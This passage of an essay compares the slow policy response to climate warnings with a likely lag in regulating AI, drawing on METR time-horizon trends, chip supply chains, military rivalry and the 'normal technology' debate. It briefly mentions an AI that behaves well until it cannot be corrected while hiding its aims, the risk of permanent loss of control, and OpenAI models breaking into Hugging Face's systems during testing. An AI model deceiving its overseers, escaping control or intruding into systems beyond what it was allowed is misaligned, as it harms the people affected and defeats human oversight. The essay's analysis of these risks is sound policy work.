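For AI, the nearest thing to a temperature record is METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The growth over a delay is then:

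growth = 2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Extra warming | Task length, doubling every 196 days | Task length, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02 °C | 3.6 times | 7 times |
| 2 years | 0.04 °C | 13 times | 48 times |
| 4 years | 0.08 °C | 170 times | 2,300 times |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. After four years of growth, that horizon would be a year of full-time work at the slower rate and about 14 years at the faster rate.

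Such an extrapolation is not very reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Even a 10 percent change, however, could move the 2,300 to anywhere between 1,100 and 5,400. Equal multiples of task length are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

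More importantly, the time horizon measures capability, not harm. METR's chart does not show the likelihood of an AI takeover, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Economists have at least tried to convert degrees of warming into lost output, but nobody has a formula that converts a longer time horizon into a chance of catastrophe. A 2,300-fold increase might do no great harm if developers can keep their systems under control, while a much smaller increase could do great harm if they can't.

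Rapid AI progress makes rules and forecasts go out of date. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too cautious. The European Union took three years to pass the AI Act. Each year of delay therefore does more harm for AI than for climate, and legislators can't speed up to match.

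### A danger that is harder to measure

Negotiators at Kyoto could give each country a limit in tonnes because chemists know how much carbon dioxide a given fuel releases. The negotiators also had an agreed theory of how those emissions would affect the climate. An AI treaty would need a similar quantity to limit, but the quantities available are poor candidates.

METR's time-horizon measure has been hard to maintain. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy for the best models. Correcting one modelling mistake had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). The group has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes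 these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

The EU law avoids this problem by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. Inspectors can check that number, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. This difference should make the AI lag longer, because opponents of a limit can dispute the measure as well as the danger, and a government that wants to cheat can do so more easily.

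### A few developers instead of billions of emitters

Almost everyone on Earth causes some carbon dioxide emissions, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Nvidia sells most of the chips these companies use, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest features on those chips. A rule covering these companies and a few dozen large data centres would apply to nearly all training of the most capable models.

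This should make the lag shorter, and the ozone treaty supports the idea. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate. But a small industry can also organise against a rule more easily than millions of motorists can. The advantage also may not last, because some developers publish their models' weights, and no government can recall the copies.

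### No proven remedy to require

The CFC makers could switch to other chemicals. Energy companies eventually had substitutes too, although in 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as in 2023, according to Second Thoughts. Growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. But Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this year's projected 0.4 percent fall in emissions largely to an oil shock from the conflict with Iran, and says clean technology is not yet spreading fast enough for a lasting decline.

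AI researchers have no proven method of controlling a system more capable than people. A law can require developers to test, report or stop, but it can't require them to use a technique that nobody has invented. Solar power is now often cheaper or better than coal, but Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever have the same advantage over unsafe AI. That is probably too pessimistic about ordinary failures, because customers don't want a system that ignores their instructions. It is more convincing about rare or hidden failures, which customers would not notice before buying.

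Replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding much of the world's machinery for many trillions of dollars, while Second Thoughts expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount by comparison. Stopping AI development is also easier for now. Many countries would have lost most of their electricity if they had closed their coal plants in 1990, but a country that stops training larger models can keep using the ones it has. It would still give up whatever medicines and other benefits the larger models might have produced. Weak rules should therefore come sooner for AI than they did for climate, but rules that make advanced systems safe, rather than just preventing them from being built, could take longer.

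### Shared danger and military rivalry

Climate damage falls mostly on people other than those who cause it, while an AI catastrophe could kill the executives and officials who allowed it. Their interest in protecting themselves should shorten the lag between warning and action. But the leader in AI gets most of the profit and power, while everyone shares the danger. A company or country that stops developing AI gives up all of its gain and removes only the part of the risk that its rivals would not have created anyway.

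Military rivalry also makes AI harder to limit than carbon emissions. AI can help armies find targets, write cyberattacks and design weapons, whereas emitting more carbon dioxide doesn't make an army stronger. Second Thoughts suggests that nuclear weapons may be a better precedent than climate in some respects. In 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and only a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, underwater and in space. So rivals can accept binding limits, but in that case each side could detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. Limits on AI would be harder to check from outside, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are doing.

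Fear of AI can be a reason to build it faster. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so unlike earlier inventions, the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction and not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Governments that accepted the climate warnings had no comparable reason to burn more coal. Of all the differences between the two cases, rivalry seems the most likely to delay an international treaty.

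### Whether small harms would give warning

Climate damage mostly grows gradually. A flood or heatwave today resembles the worse ones scientists expect later, so people can learn from it. However, the IPCC says it can't rule out abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

Small harms from AI misuse are similarly useful and should shorten the lag. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into one hospital's computers shows what a larger group could do to many hospitals. AI incidents can also be easier to explain than extreme weather, because computers keep records of what a model did. Investigators may trace the cause in days, while climate scientists needed decades to develop ways of estimating how much warming had contributed to a particular heatwave.

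The danger Bostrom described, a system that behaves well until nobody can correct it, comes with less warning. If such a system existed, several years without incidents would look much the same as several years with safe AI. An early system might still expose the problem by acting clumsily, but governments that wait for this are counting on the first system with bad aims to be bad at hiding them.

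### AI as a normal technology

If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right, there is little reason to compare AI with climate at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption. They think adoption can lag decades behind in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electrification. Inventors had electric motors in the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around the new machines. *AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

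On this view, AI danger arises separately in hospitals, banks and weapons, rather than building up in one place as carbon dioxide does in the air. Regulators and managers can deal with it in each setting as adoption proceeds, so a slow response would be ordinary caution. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient, such as better cybersecurity, to limits on who may build AI. They warn that drastic controls designed for a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

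Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the use of extinction probabilities. In a 2024 essay, they described three ways to estimate a risk: counting past cases, calculating from an accepted theory, and asking people for their judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have craters to count and laws of motion to apply. Estimates of extinction from AI rest on judgement alone, so they conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers.

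They are largely right that the numbers are unreliable, but a government can act without an exact number, as the waiting test showed. The IPCC includes ice-sheet collapse in its risk assessments because scientists can't rule it out, even where they can't give a precise probability. The IPCC does have better grounds for concern than AI forecasters do, since ice sheets have collapsed before. So the argument works against a policy that depends on a figure such as 10 percent, but not against one that makes sense across a wide range of figures, such as requiring developers to report accidents.

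Their claim about slow adoption does not show that AI is much like earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that the effects of a different kind of technology can also arrive gradually. Slow adoption also does not protect people from harms that occur without it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, before any hospital or court had to decide whether to use them.

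AI has been adopted fastest in AI development itself, where researchers did not need decades to reorganize their work around it. Lifland and colleagues quote METR's guess that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, which Good called an intelligence explosion.)

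This evidence comes from one company and does not show that progress will keep speeding up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks it strongly supports an earlier date for fully automated AI research but only moderately supports a runaway acceleration afterwards. He argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold researchers back, but that such a shortage could still slow them later.

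Other findings from November favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. Naam tested extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but people use those extrapolations to predict superintelligence.

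By the end of 2026, the normal-technology view described the wider economy fairly well, since AI had not yet had a large effect on growth or employment. It described AI companies much less well, which is a serious exception because a loss of control could begin there. The view is also hard to test by looking at individual products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says it is strange that some readers accepted the thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. One impressive model would not refute it either. Several years in which AI researchers' output rose steeply without running into a shortage of computing power or human judgement would be much stronger evidence against it.

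### When a late response no longer helps

People who fear a permanent loss of control of AI have the opposite complaint, that the climate comparison makes delay look too safe. Late emissions cuts still help. Warming is nearly proportional to total emissions, so a tonne avoided in 2050 prevents about as much warming as a tonne avoided today. Even overshooting a temperature target is partly reversible, since the IPCC expects temperatures to fall gradually if people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

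No later law would help after a permanent loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of unregulated development carries a 3 percent chance of such a loss. Over a four-year delay, the chance would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 percent. In the other 89 percent of cases, the delay would appear to have done no harm, and a government could easily take that as evidence that waiting was safe.

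The contrast with climate is real but not absolute. Seas would keep rising for centuries even after temperatures began to fall, and extinct species will not return. Carbon Brief quotes Ed Hawkins, an IPCC author, as saying that for many effects of warming "there's no going back". Some AI catastrophes, meanwhile, would leave people able to respond. If a disease engineered with the help of AI models killed millions, the survivors could still regulate those models.

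The argument also depends on there being a point of no return that AI development is approaching. Without evidence for this, the same reasoning would justify drastic action against any imagined disaster from which nobody could recover. There is now some evidence that AI speeds up AI research, and with such evidence, the lack of a second chance is a strong reason to act before the proof is complete. This difference could make the AI lag far more harmful than the climate lag, though we can't use it to predict how long the AI lag will be.

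### Findings that do not depend on carbon dioxide

How long it took to act on climate warnings is a poor guide to AI, because that delay depended on slow warming, billions of emitters and the price of clean energy. The hope that cheaper substitutes will eventually make up for weak policy also applies poorly to AI.

Findings about how institutions behave transfer better from climate to AI. Expert committees settle on moderate advice because their members have to agree, whatever the subject. A burst of public attention achieves more when somebody has already drafted a law, as the EU had by 2023. Companies can accept that a danger exists and still fight a specific rule that would bind them, as oil companies eventually did and several AI companies already have.

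Voluntary promises may be even less reliable in AI than they were on climate. The industrial countries that missed their voluntary 1992 target had little to gain from missing it beyond cheaper energy. An AI company that keeps a burdensome promise while its rivals break theirs could lose customers, researchers and influence over how AI is built.
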